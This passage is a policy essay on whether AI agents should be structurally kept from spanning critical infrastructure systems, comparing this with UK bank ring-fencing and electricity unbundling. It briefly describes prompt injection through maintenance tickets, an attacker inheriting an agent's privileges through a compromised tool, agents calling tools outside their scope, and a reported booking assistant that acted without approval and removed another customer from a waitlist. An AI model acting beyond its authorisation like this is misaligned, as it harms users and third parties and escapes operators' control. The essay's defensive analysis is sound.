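# Should AI agents be structurally separated from critical infrastructure access?

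## The proposal, its terms and the argument for it

AI agents are programs, built on an AI model, that plan and take actions through tools with limited human input between steps. A water company might give an agent access to maintenance tickets, in which staff and contractors describe faults, to sensor records for flow, pressure and vibration, and to the pump controls. When a ticket mentions a noisy pump, the agent checks the vibration history, slows that pump down and speeds up its neighbour to hold the pressure. This access also means that a bad ticket could affect physical equipment. If a contractor names the wrong pump, or an outsider plants a sentence in the ticket that the model treats as an instruction (known as prompt injection), the agent could change pump settings that should have been left alone.

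Structural separation is a proposal to close that route by dividing access. No agent that works in the company's office systems could also change how its pumps run, and no agent could act across several critical systems, such as a region's water supply and its electricity. The rule would apply no matter how reliable the agent seemed or how useful the connection was.

The pump-changing agent is still more a plan than common practice. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz (2026), writing for fellow water engineers in *Agentic AI In The Water Sector*, describe a nearly identical agent as the next step for utilities. DC Water, the utility in Washington, reports that nearly 70% of its employees use AI tools, including agents, but for more modest work such as tracking outreach and summarising long documents (AWWA, *An AI series*, 2026). Energy may be further along. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is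 racing to adopt AI*, reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control of physical processes and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms.

### Agents, infrastructure and the Purdue model

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) identify two features that distinguish agents from other software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on other systems, such as a flight-booking website. It can also work from a request that leaves many details unstated, whereas a conventional program needs exact instructions.

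Agents also vary in autonomy and capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently of its user an agent acts, and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks. Access is a separate property, set by the operator. An agent without credentials for the pumps cannot change them directly, however capable it is, but even a mediocre agent can do a lot of damage if it has an administrator's password.

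Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, payments and telecoms, whose disruption would seriously harm safety, health, security or the economy. The US government counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. Companies in these sectors use information technology (IT) for office work such as email, billing and tickets, and operational technology (OT) to monitor or control physical equipment.

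Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe what lies between the two. It sorts a company's devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. The descriptions below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies. The guide combines levels 4 and 5, but the examples here separate them into a site's own business systems (level 4) and the company-wide network (level 5).

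| Level | What sits there | Example in the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A pressure sensor; the pump's motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The small industrial computer that holds the pump at its set speed |
| 2 | Local supervision | The screen from which an operator runs one pumping station |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past sensor readings |
| 4 | Site business systems | Maintenance tickets and crew schedules |
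| 5 | Company-wide business network | Email, payroll and purchasing |

The water company's agent covers an unusual span of levels, reading at level 4, querying at level 3 and acting on level 1. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which most current agents run on, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. If the historian pushes a copy of its readings to the office side, the agent can study the pump without any connection back to it. A boundary at level 3 can therefore block the agent's commands while still letting it see the pump's readings.

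### Structural and behavioural rules

A structural rule limits who may own, hold or reach something, while a behavioural rule governs how those with access must behave. Competition policy uses the same terms. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of structural against behavioural measures when they privatise or liberalise an industry. If a company owns both the electricity grid and some of the power stations that depend on it, a behavioural rule would require it to treat rival power stations fairly and leave a regulator to check, whereas a structural rule would take the grid away from it.

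Much of the case for structural separation rests on the limits of what a regulator can detect. In a passage in the OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities for Competition* (2001), the US Federal Trade Commission warned that a grid owner might discriminate by subtly lowering the quality of service, which is harder to identify and measure than an outright refusal.

The behavioural approach for an agent is to train or instruct the model never to change a pump on the basis of a ticket alone. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of work to driver training, and compare systems outside the agent to traffic lights and roundabouts. Their distinction is close to the one between behavioural and structural measures, but it isn't the same, because their examples of traffic infrastructure include speed limits enforced by cameras. A speed camera is outside the car but still polices behaviour, whereas a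 structural rule works like a bollard, which physically blocks the car.

Some evidence suggests that instructions alone are a weak barrier. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe more than 20 agents that Microsoft runs on its data-centre networks. They report that language-model agents regularly try to call tools outside their declared scope because the model hallucinates an ability. A small Australian case is further evidence. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, drew attention to a news report of an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes its user was not yet entitled to book. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo it. The booking system allowed these actions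 even though the user had not approved any of them.

### What separation adds to existing controls

Security teams already have several ways to limit an agent, and people often confuse them with structural separation. The water company example shows how they differ from it.

Least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises tickets gets no access to the pumps. An agent that must hold the pressure steady while a crew repairs pump 3 needs all its connections, so least privilege allows them. The principle takes the task as given, whereas a structural rule limits which tasks a company may give to one agent. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes two problems that a review of permissions one by one can miss. An agent with no access to the pumps may have the authority to approve another agent's access. A ticket agent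 may also write work orders that a pump agent reads, so that their limited permissions combine into the set that the company meant to avoid.

Separation of duties splits a sensitive action between two parties. The agent could propose a new pump speed but not approve it, though it could still have access to both the tickets and the pumps. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the control is also weaker when one agent acts and another reviews than when two humans do. This is likely because two agents built on the same model tend to be fooled by the same false ticket.

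Network segmentation divides a network into zones and lets traffic pass between them only at guarded points. It would block a direct connection from the ticket server to the pump controller, but not an agent that holds valid credentials in both zones and goes through the guarded point as an authorised engineer would.

With human approval, the agent keeps its access, but a person must agree before the final command goes through. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz favour this for water utilities. In their example, the agent reports that a pump is losing efficiency, recommends switching to another, and waits for a yes or a no. They treat this as a stage that can be relaxed as trust builds, when the agent might change chemical dosing by up to 10% without asking.

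The structural counterpart to all these is a permission partition, which divides access rights so that no single agent or credential holds rights on both sides of a boundary. Under a partition, the water company could run one agent that reads tickets, studies exported sensor records and sends advice to an engineer, and another that adjusts pumps from live readings and never sees a ticket or an email. It could not run one agent that does both, even with a person approving each change, because that agent's credentials would still reach both sides. The same rule would stop a contractor that serves a water company and a power company from using one agent in both control rooms. In practice a partition depends on other controls, since segmentation helps to enforce the boundary and least privilege limits access on each side.

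*After the AI Crash* (2026) makes a different proposal under a similar name, "Glass-Steagall for AI". The name refers to the 1933 US law that split commercial from investment banking. The proposal would separate algorithms from data centres, which would regulate the structure of the industry but could leave an agent's permissions unchanged.

### The argument in four premises

The case for separating agents from critical infrastructure runs as follows.

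1. An agent with access to several critical systems can carry one failure into all of them.
2. A boundary on permissions would stop most such failures.
3. The boundary would last.
4. It would cost less than the harm it prevents.

If all four hold, operators should adopt the boundary, and regulators have a reason to require it where operators would not bear the full harm.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that an agent can spread a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies from allied countries, describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges,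 alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. A failure can also start without an attacker. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz imagine an agent that mistakes a sensor reading for the demand of a fire hose and opens a valve that drains a tank. Both cases are hypothetical, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they would happen.

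Whether a boundary would stop most of it depends on containment, the share of failures starting on one side that do not reach the other. This part of the argument faces serious objections. If the same model runs on both sides, one flaw in it can cause failures on both at once without anything crossing the boundary, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Failures can also cross as information. An agent with no access to the pumps can still write a persuasive but mistaken recommendation, and an engineer or another agent may act on it. Parisel treats any channel between two agents as open in both directions, because even a one-way handover of a task can bring back content with hidden instructions in it.

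Whether the boundary would last depends mostly on the people who maintain it. Managers relax controls when nothing has gone wrong, and an accepted form of this habit is to start by approving every action an agent takes and later allow some without approval. The same habit would gradually weaken the boundary as managers granted exceptions. A company could also follow the letter of the rule by letting a supplier's agent hold the pump credentials while its own agent sends requests to that supplier. This would be regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to escape a rule while its risk stays much the same.

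Partitioning agents has a drawback, because much of their appeal comes from working across functions. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz recommend them because they can reason across operations, maintenance, energy markets and administration, whereas older automation tunes a single process. A partition gives up some of the savings from doing these activities together, which economists call economies of scope.

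A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose that *f* failures a year start on the office side, that a share *k*₀ of them would stay there without any boundary and a share *k*₁ would stay there with one, and that each failure that reaches the pumps does harm *H*. The boundary is worth having if

*f* × (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × *H* > *C*,

where *C* is its yearly cost, including any harm from slower responses to a burst main. Take invented figures: one failure a year, 98% of which would stay in the office anyway and 99.5% with the boundary, and £200 million of harm for each one that crosses. The boundary stops three quarters of the crossings and is worth £3 million a year. If exceptions eat away half of that protection, it is worth £1.5 million. The word "most" in the second premise turns out to be less important than it looks, because a boundary that stopped only a third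 of the crossings could still pay for itself if *H* were large enough. The trouble is that *k*₀ and *k*₁ are both close to one and the answer depends on the small gap between them, which a few quiet years at one company cannot measure.

### Rival positions

Some would keep agents out of control systems altogether. The OT guidance from nine agencies leans partly this way, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings because they can produce plausible falsehoods. It does not call for a ban, but it asks operators to limit active control by AI where no human is in the loop. An outright exclusion would be easy for an inspector to check. However, it would rule out the pump agent that receives no tickets, which a partition would allow, and it would do nothing about an office agent with unrestricted access to a company's payments.

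Others would give agents broad access and monitor them closely. Lee, whose company Dragos sells security monitoring for industrial systems, does not defend broad access as such, but he ranks visibility above everything except governance. His best evidence is that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their OT detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 across the industry. Firms that pay for thorough monitoring are probably better defended in other ways, so monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Monitoring catches failures that the designers of a partition did not anticipate, and any partition would need it as well. Its weakness is speed. Five days is quick for containing ransomware but would be very slow for catching a fault in a pump, and CISA and its partners warn that where AI acts directly on controls, problems can escalate before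 operators notice.

A narrower form of separation would apply only to actions that change physical equipment. Malik and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, describe something close to it. The company's agents may read widely and, within limits, write to office systems, but they cannot write to network devices. An agent that finds a fault hands the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months. They present the design as a middle way between confining agents to read-only sandboxes, which limits their usefulness, and giving them the same privileges as the people they serve. For a water company, this narrower rule may capture most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. It fits finance badly, because a payment can do great harm without changing any physical equipment. *Could financial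 infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, notes that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have all announced plans to build payments into agents' work.

### Why banks and utilities are the comparison

Agents have not worked in critical infrastructure long enough to show whether a boundary around them would last or what it would cost over decades. Banks and utilities have operated under structural rules long enough to give some evidence on both. The UK's ring-fencing regime makes large banking groups keep retail banking in a legally and financially independent entity. Unbundling splits a utility's network from its competitive activities by requiring separate accounts, management, legal entities or owners. In both cases a government decided that supervising the conduct of an integrated firm was not enough, and firms then had years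 to adapt, object and look for ways around the rules.

The two reforms had different aims. The UK adopted ring-fencing after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 so that losses in investment banking would not bring down the accounts and payments that households depend on. Governments unbundled utilities mainly to promote competition. The OECD expected competition to bring innovation, efficiency, wider consumer choice and more narrowly targeted regulation, but did not list resilience among the benefits. Ring-fencing is therefore the closer model for the claim that a boundary contains failures. Unbundling is more relevant to cost, durability, and whether an essential service stays reliable after a split that was not meant to make it safer.

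Neither closely matches how a partition would work. The OECD concluded that a network owner has both the incentive and the ability to hold back its rivals, and selling the network removes the incentive. A partition removes only the agent's ability to act on both the water company's tickets and its pumps, and the company still has the same reasons to connect them.

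## What UK bank ring-fencing insulates and how far it has been tested

The UK's ring-fence separates the high-street bank inside it from an investment bank outside it that has the same shareholders. Its record is therefore directly relevant to whether a boundary within one organisation can contain a failure.

### From the financial crisis to the 2013 Act

During the crisis of 2007–2008, the UK authorities had few ways to wind up a large bank in an orderly way, and taxpayers took on losses that in theory should have fallen on the banks' lenders. In June 2010 the Treasury set up the Independent Commission on Banking under John Vickers, an Oxford economist, and it reported in September 2011. Besides protecting everyday banking, the commission wanted to make it easier to handle any failing bank without public money. It also wanted to weaken the expectation of a rescue, because lenders who count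 on a bailout charge a big bank too little for its risks, which encourages it to take more of them.

Some people urged the commission to go further and stop any group from owning both kinds of bank. Vickers later told MPs, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), that the commission had thought this the wrong approach. He said that when a ring-fenced bank is barred from an activity, another part of the group can usually carry it out, and that he cared more about whether insured retail deposits were funding it.

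Parliament adopted the ring-fence in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 and, according to HM Treasury's *Ring-fencing reforms* (2022), gave banks six years to comply. The regime took full effect on 1 January 2019. It now covers five groups (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander), according to the government's latest review, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). Smaller banks and those that do little trading are exempt.

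Few other countries have anything as strict. The UK had an unusual amount to lose, since its banks' assets were 531% of GDP in 2008, against 94% in the United States. By 2016 the UK figure had fallen to 392%, about the same as France's. The 2008 figures are from the Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), which the 2013 Act required, and which is usually called the Skeoch Review after its chair, Keith Skeoch.

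### Which activities go on which side

*CP10/26* (2026), a consultation paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, sets out the legal definitions. The core activity is accepting deposits, and the related services are paying money in, withdrawing it or making payments, and overdrafts. The main excluded activity is "dealing in investments as principal", which means trading them on the bank's own account. Much other business may be done on either side of the ring-fence.

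| Must be inside the fence | May be on either side | Must be outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits from individuals and small businesses | Mortgages and company loans | Most trading on the bank's own account |
| Overdrafts on those accounts | Deposits from large companies | Commodities trading |
| Paying in and withdrawing from those accounts | Trade finance and other payment services | Lending to most other financial firms |
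| | Simple derivatives for business customers | Branches and subsidiaries outside the European Economic Area |

Banks have made different choices about the activities that the law allows on either side of the fence. Barclays built a small ring-fenced bank and a large entity outside it for its international and investment business, while Lloyds put nearly everything inside. At the 2023 hearing, the MP Anthony Browne estimated that only 5% or 10% of Lloyds lay outside the fence and questioned how such a small part could bring down the rest. Vickers replied that the shape and size of banks change over time. Even so, the law insulates some banks from much more than others.

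The bans also have exceptions. A ring-fenced bank may sell simple derivatives, for instance to an importer that wants to fix next year's exchange rate. HM Treasury lists the caps on this business in a July 2026 consultation paper with the same title as the May review. One cap keeps the net market risk from customers' deals, after hedging, below 0.5% of the bank's own funds. The ring-fenced bank therefore carries some trading risk, but the amount should be too small to threaten depositors.

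### A trading loss and its routes to depositors

Suppose the investment bank in one of these groups loses £15 billion on derivatives in a month, more than all its capital (the figures are invented). If the same legal entity also held the group's deposits, the loss would immediately reduce the capital that protects depositors. The ban on trading inside the ring-fenced bank prevents this. The loss instead falls on the investment bank's capital and then on its lenders, who have no claim on the ring-fenced bank because it is a separate company.

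If the ring-fenced bank has lent £1 billion to its group's investment bank and the investment bank fails, it could lose that £1 billion. It may not lend to another group's investment bank, but it may lend to its own if it offers the same terms it would offer an unrelated borrower and holds capital against the loan. These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. During the 2026 review, some banks asked for permission to share funding across the fence without holding that capital. Others worried that this would undermine depositors' confidence. HM Treasury rejected the request because it would make the two sides more dependent on each other and make core services harder to keep going if one of them failed.

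The parent company might also try to save the investment bank at the expense of the ring-fenced retail bank, perhaps by having the retail bank buy the investment bank's bad assets at a generous price. Arm's-length pricing rules forbid such a purchase. The ring-fenced bank also has its own capital and liquidity requirements and its own board, which the regulator expects to depart from the shareholder's instructions where the ring-fencing rules require it. The ring-fenced bank also may not become liable for pensions the group has promised to staff outside the ring-fence.

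Losses can also spread indirectly. If the investment bank defaults, the firms that traded with it are hurt, and so is any retail bank that had lent to those firms. The law therefore bars a ring-fenced bank from exposures to most other financial institutions, though not to building societies or other ring-fenced banks.

An investment bank's collapse could also cut retail customers off from their money, even if the retail bank itself lost none. If the investment bank employed the engineers who ran the payment systems, those systems might stop when it failed. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules on shared services, a ring-fenced bank may take regular services from its group only if they come from inside the ring-fence or from a dedicated service company. Its contracts for services that support retail deposits must also stay in force if another group member gets into financial trouble.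 In July 2026 the regulator proposed deleting these rules, arguing that its general rules for keeping critical services running through a bank's failure now offer similar protection.

### What still gets across

None of these rules stops customers from associating two banks that belong to the same group. Skeoch's panel thought the fence might reduce the damage to the retail bank's reputation. Deposit insurance covered only about half of the £1.9 trillion held in ring-fenced banks at the end of 2020. Anyone with money above the insured limit has a reason to move it on hearing that the group is in trouble, so a run can happen even without a financial link between the two banks.

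Shared services are another gap. The rules address a supplier failing because the group has run out of money, not software faults. If one service company runs the computers for both banks, a bad update could take down both banks' systems even while both are solvent.

The largest gap is a recession. Royal Bank of Scotland, the most notorious UK failure of the crisis, looks like the obvious case for ring-fencing, but trading accounted for a minority of its losses. The Skeoch Review gives the figures for 2007 to 2010:

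| Source of loss | £ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Credit trading | 17.7 | 22% |
| Loans that went bad | 32.5 | 40% |
| Goodwill, the premium paid for businesses it had bought | 30.5 | 38% |

Ring-fencing would have kept the trading losses away from depositors. But the bad loans were nearly twice as large, and the law lets a group keep many such loans in the same ring-fenced bank as its deposits. Skeoch's panel added that HBOS, Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley and the Dunfermline Building Society all failed without doing any investment banking. Vickers disputes part of this, telling MPs that much of HBOS's trouble came from abroad, including Australia, and that ring-fencing should apply to that kind of business.

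Ring-fencing has also made the retail banks more alike. UK mortgages make up more than 80% of their lending, so a fall in house prices would hit them all at once. The Bank of England's stress tests suggest that UK banks could survive a drop of about a third in property prices. Vickers responds to the worry about mortgages by arguing that banks need enough capital for the risks they take, wherever the ring-fence runs. That seems right, but it implies that separation does little about a shock that hits both sides together, such as a recession, which is the banking equivalent of a common-cause failure.

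Even a loss that stays outside the fence may cost the public money. The 2011 commission treated retail deposits and overdrafts as the services that had to continue. Regulators now also consider many activities outside the fence critical, including derivatives, securities lending and the safekeeping of investors' assets. The Bank of England told Skeoch's panel that it probably could not let an entity that carries out these activities simply go bust, because the damage to the economy would be too great. Depositors might be safe, but the government would still have to decide whether to rescue the part of the group outside the fence.

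### What the two official reviews concluded

Skeoch's panel judged in March 2022 that ring-fencing was "worth retaining at present", based on confidential data from banks and regulators, a public call for evidence and more than 100 meetings. The panel concluded that UK retail banking was safer than before the financial crisis and that ring-fencing had contributed, though it expected the benefit to shrink over time.

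Its evidence for that contribution is uneven. The clearest evidence is a capital buffer that applies only to ring-fenced banks and large building societies, so the retail side of a big group holds capital it would not otherwise need. The panel also accepted the regulator's view that ring-fenced banks are easier to supervise. This is plausible, because their balance sheets consist mostly of mortgages, business loans and customers' deposits, but the regulator is judging a regime it runs. The panel thought the fence would protect the retail part of a failing bank only in "very narrow scenarios", where the trouble came solely from the non-ring-fenced part. It found no gain for simple retail banks that had little to separate.

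The panel gave ring-fencing almost no credit for reducing the expectation of a bailout. The Bank of England had estimated that this implicit guarantee was worth about £45 billion to the shareholders of UK banks in 2010 and less than £5 billion by the end of 2016. The Bank and the main credit rating agencies attributed the fall mainly to new powers for handling failed banks. The timing is consistent with this, since ring-fencing did not take effect until 2019, although investors had known since 2013 that it was coming.

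Researchers at the Bank of England and Warwick Business School published a study of short-term money markets in October 2022. Vickers told MPs that the study found ring-fencing had lowered borrowing costs for the ring-fenced entities without measurably raising them for the rest of the group. The researchers attributed the saving to less risk-taking, not to a stronger belief in a government rescue. According to HM Treasury's *Aligning the ring-fencing and resolution regimes* (2023), some respondents to a government call for evidence did not recognise the effect or thought it came from the size of their groups. The study is still better evidence than testimony, because lenders in these markets had money at stake. However, it measures how safe they thought the banks were, not how well ring-fencing works when a bank fails.

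The Treasury's review of May 2026 was more favourable. It described the fence as a "circuit breaker" that protects depositors as markets change, and it kept the basic structure while loosening many of the details. The government worked with the Bank of England, consulted the ring-fenced banks and others in the industry, and looked at comparable countries. The review gave no new estimate of the effect on resilience, relying instead on Skeoch's findings and on reasoning about how separation should work. Little of the change in tone since 2022 therefore comes from new evidence about stability.

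### Why eight quiet years prove little

The main purpose of ring-fencing is to contain a failure in the investment bank. No ring-fenced group has failed since 2019, so this has not been tested in practice.

Nor does the record show that the fence makes failures rarer. Skeoch counted seven groups in the regime and there are now five, which gives roughly 50 group-years of experience since 2019. Suppose that a large bank would fail once in 100 years without a fence and once in 200 years with one. The chance of seeing no failures in 50 group-years is then

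0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% without the fence, and 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78% with it.

A clean record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if ring-fencing halves the risk as it is if ring-fencing has no effect. The calculation also assumes that banks fail independently, but they tend to fail together, which makes the record even weaker evidence.

Other reforms make it even harder to tell how much ring-fencing has helped. In 2007 the major UK banks held top-quality capital worth 4.3% of their risk-weighted assets, and by the time of Skeoch's review the ratio was more than three times as high. Regulators had also introduced annual stress tests, liquidity requirements and personal accountability for senior managers. The reforms were partly planned together. In 2011 the trade publication Retail Banker International reported that the commission wanted UK retail banks to be ring-fenced and to hold equity worth 10%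 of their risk-weighted assets. Vickers ranked much stronger capital high among the reasons why banks are safer. Governments and central banks also supported the whole economy during the pandemic. Skeoch's panel said that ring-fencing's share of the improvement was hard to measure, and it did not give a figure.

Comparing countries might help isolate the effect of ring-fencing, because most countries strengthened bank capital and resolution without it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that the implicit government guarantee had shrunk for systemically important banks around the world. This suggests that ring-fencing isn't necessary to shrink the guarantee, but it doesn't show whether ring-fencing would contain a loss.

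The closest ring-fencing has come to a real test was in March 2023, when the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which was not ring-fenced, failed. The Bank of England arranged its sale to HSBC's ring-fenced bank, and the government had to modify the ring-fencing rules to allow the sale. Skeoch's panel had warned a year earlier that any business a ring-fenced bank bought would have to comply with the rules at once, which could rule out the most likely rescuers in an emergency. HM Treasury reports that some respondents took the episode as proof that ring-fencing is too rigid, while others thought it showed the danger of relying on resolution alone. It is better evidence for the first view, because ring-fencing complicated the rescue and the episode did not test whether it could stop a loss from spreading.

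An infrastructure operator would face the same difficulty if it partitioned its agents and tightened its monitoring in the same year. It could learn more about each change by introducing them at different times or sites, which Parliament could hardly have done with the country's largest banks.

### Whether resolution now does the same work

The most serious objection to the ring-fence is that the UK has since found a better way to deal with a failing bank, called resolution. The Bank of England can use its resolution powers over a weekend to keep a bank open while its investors pay for its losses. The usual plan for a large group is a "bail-in", in which the Bank writes off shareholders' stakes as needed and turns debt into new shares to restore the group's capital. Large banks must have enough debt that can be converted this way in place beforehand. Because a bail-in covers the whole group,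 it keeps critical services going on both sides of the fence.

Skeoch's panel concluded that resolution was making ring-fencing less necessary. It recommended that the Treasury consider a power to release banks from the fence once the authorities judged them "resolvable", or able to fail in an orderly way. The panel also said that the fence might get in the way during the critical weekend of a resolution. The Bank of England might need to suspend ring-fencing rules and use spare capital in the retail bank to support the investment bank, a transfer the fence exists to prevent. The industry body UK Finance (2023) agreed that it was time to reassess whether the UK needed the regime.

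Vickers disagrees, because he thinks ring-fencing and resolution powers are complementary. He told MPs that a fence has four benefits: insulation from shocks, healthier incentives and culture inside banks, easier resolution, and the option of setting different capital requirements for retail and international banking. Perfect resolution powers would replace only one of these. He also argued that the fence helps resolution, because a group already made up of separable parts is easier to take apart than the old RBS would have been. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took a similar view while the Treasury was reviewing the policy. Central Banking's *BoE’s Ramsden defends UK’s ring-fencing regime* quotes him as calling the fence a "critical part" of the system.

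Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust a plan that has never faced a big failure. Browne suggested to Skeoch that nobody will know whether a bank is resolvable until the next crisis, in which case no bank should ever be released from ring-fencing. Skeoch thought the authorities could set a very high bar and judge whether a bank met it, but he also said that the chance of needing public money when a major bank fails would never reach zero, and that 5% or 10% was a realistic aim. The respondents to the government's call for evidence agreed that releasing banks one by one would be hard to manage, since a bank might pass the test one year and fail it the next.

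Skeoch's figure can be used to estimate roughly what the fence could add. If resolution would fall short one time in ten, and the fence would protect the public in a third of those cases, the risk to the public would drop to about one in fifteen. The assumed third is the weak point. Vickers expects resolution to work when a single bank is in trouble, but of a crisis in which "the whole fleet is going down" he said, "I just do not know". In such a crisis, losses are also likely to appear on both sides of the fence at once, which is when the fence helps least. Resolution and the fence complement each other in a trading disaster at one bank, but in a general collapse they could well fail together, and stronger capital would probably matter more than either.

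The government has kept both ring-fencing and bail-in, and in practice they already overlap. The Bank of England requires each ring-fenced bank to hold between 75% and 90% of the loss-absorbing resources it would need if it stood alone, so part of the money for any bail-in would already be in the bank that holds the deposits.

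## How utilities were unbundled and what happened to reliability

Unbundling has a much fuller record than ring-fencing, because power cuts are frequent and network companies have counted them for decades, whereas no ring-fenced bank has failed. The main aim of unbundling was competition, so any effect on reliability was a by-product.

### From separate accounts to separate owners

Traditional electric utilities often generated power, carried it long distances over a high-voltage transmission grid, delivered it through local distribution networks and sold it to customers. Power stations and retailers can compete, but a second set of wires down every street would be wasteful. Reformers therefore kept the wires as a regulated monopoly and looked for ways to stop the owners of the wires from favouring their own power stations and retailers. The table sets out five degrees of separation, from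 lightest to strictest.

| Degree | What changes | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The utility publishes audited accounts for its network | Hidden subsidies between the network and other businesses | New Zealand's local power companies in the mid-1990s |
| Management | The network gets its own managers | One manager running both the network and the power stations | The French grid operator RTE as a division of the power company EDF, 2000–2005 |
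| Legal entity | The network becomes a company with its own board | The parent's managers running the network directly | RTE as a subsidiary of EDF, from 2005 |
| Independent system operator | An outside body runs the grid, while the wires keep their owners | Owners of wires deciding whose power flows | PJM, in the eastern United States |
| Ownership | The network has different shareholders | Any profit from favouring an affiliate | National Grid in Britain |

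The last three examples come from *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks* (Pollitt, 2007), a survey for the British energy regulator, and describe arrangements at that time. Britain has since moved system operation to a separate public body. The order of the first two rows is debatable. *Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2008) treats separate management as the lighter step, because a network with its own managers need not publish audited accounts.

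Separate accounts are useful only if their figures are reliable. New Zealand's network companies raised the book value of their lines and cables, which disguised their rising profits. A profit of $10 million is a 10% return on assets of $100 million, but only 5% if the company revalues the same assets at $200 million.

A separate legal entity is structured much like a ring-fenced bank, with its own board but the same shareholders as the rest of the group. An independent system operator also takes control of the grid away from those shareholders, but it can't make them build anything. Congestion arises when full lines force the operator to use more expensive power stations, and in 2006 its costs came to 7.7% of PJM's total billing. Pollitt connected this to the complaint that companies owning both power stations and wires build too few lines. Separate ownership removes the reason to build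 too few. New Zealand's 1998 law set a 10% cap on any overlap in ownership or control between a network and a company that generated or sold power.

The independent system operator is the closest of the five to a permission partition for AI agents, because it changes who may operate the equipment but not who owns it.

### What one organisation used to coordinate

Suppose an integrated utility needs to take a line out of service for two weeks of repairs, and the line carries the output of one large power station. The office that plans the repair can also schedule the station's yearly overhaul for those two weeks, so the repair causes almost no loss of output. If the line will be too small in ten years, the office can compare building a bigger line with building a new power station nearer the city. In an emergency, the control room gives orders to power stations that its own company owns.

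After a split, the station's owner may want to run during those two weeks because prices are high, while the network company wants the repair done when its crews are cheapest. Neither company bears the full cost of badly chosen dates.

Contracts, grid codes and system operators took over this work. Power stations are paid under contract for services to the grid, such as standing ready to raise their output. A grid code is a rulebook for everyone who connects to the network. It might require a wind farm to stay connected through a brief voltage spike instead of switching itself off. The system operator watches the whole grid, approves repair dates and gives instructions minute by minute.

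Pollitt expected these substitutes to work only if companies paid for them. He warned that without better information systems, a split could leave generators and the grid company with too little information about each other. Staff on each side might also lose their experience of how the other side operates. He still judged, from the balance of arguments rather than from measurement, that separate ownership would probably help security of supply, because a company that runs only a grid can concentrate on it.

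Unbundling could also either weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to invest in its network. Nillesen and Pollitt note that customers tend to see the network and the retailer as one product, so an integrated company that lets its lines decay may lose customers to other retailers. A separate network company has no retail customers to lose. However, an integrated company may avoid expanding its network because the extra capacity would let in competitors.

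### New Zealand's forced split

New Zealand's 1998 law made local power companies choose between owning wires and selling or generating power, and nearly all the retail businesses had changed hands by April 1999. In 2008, Nillesen and Pollitt described New Zealand as the only country that had forced a full split at the level of local distribution. They compared data from 28 network companies for the four years up to 1998 and the nine years that followed.

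| Average for a customer | 1995–1998 | 1999–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without power in a year | 191.4 | 136.2 |
| Interruptions in a year | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Minutes to restore supply after an interruption | 71.8 | 75.1 |

Customers spent 29% less time without power after the split, even though a severe snowstorm in June 2006 raised the final year's figure to 195 minutes. The improvement came entirely from fewer interruptions. Crews restored power no faster than before, and the small rise in the table's last row is not statistically significant. The share of electricity lost in the wires also stayed about the same.

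Nillesen and Pollitt say that they cannot show that the split caused the improvement. They had only four years of earlier data and no comparison group of companies that had not been split. Interruptions were also on a longer downward trend. At about the same time, mergers cut the number of network companies from 43 to 28 and doubled their average size, and from 2001 a regulator set thresholds for both price and quality. Investment in a network can take years to affect its reliability, so spending by the integrated companies before 1998 may explain some of the improvement.

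The New Zealand figures are reasonable evidence that a strict split need not make supply worse. But repair crews there seldom had to coordinate across the split. When a branch brings down a local line, the network company can send a crew without consulting whoever sells the electricity. Handling a fault in which a power station and the grid must respond to each other within seconds depends much more on what passes between the separated companies.

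### Safety at nuclear plants after a sale

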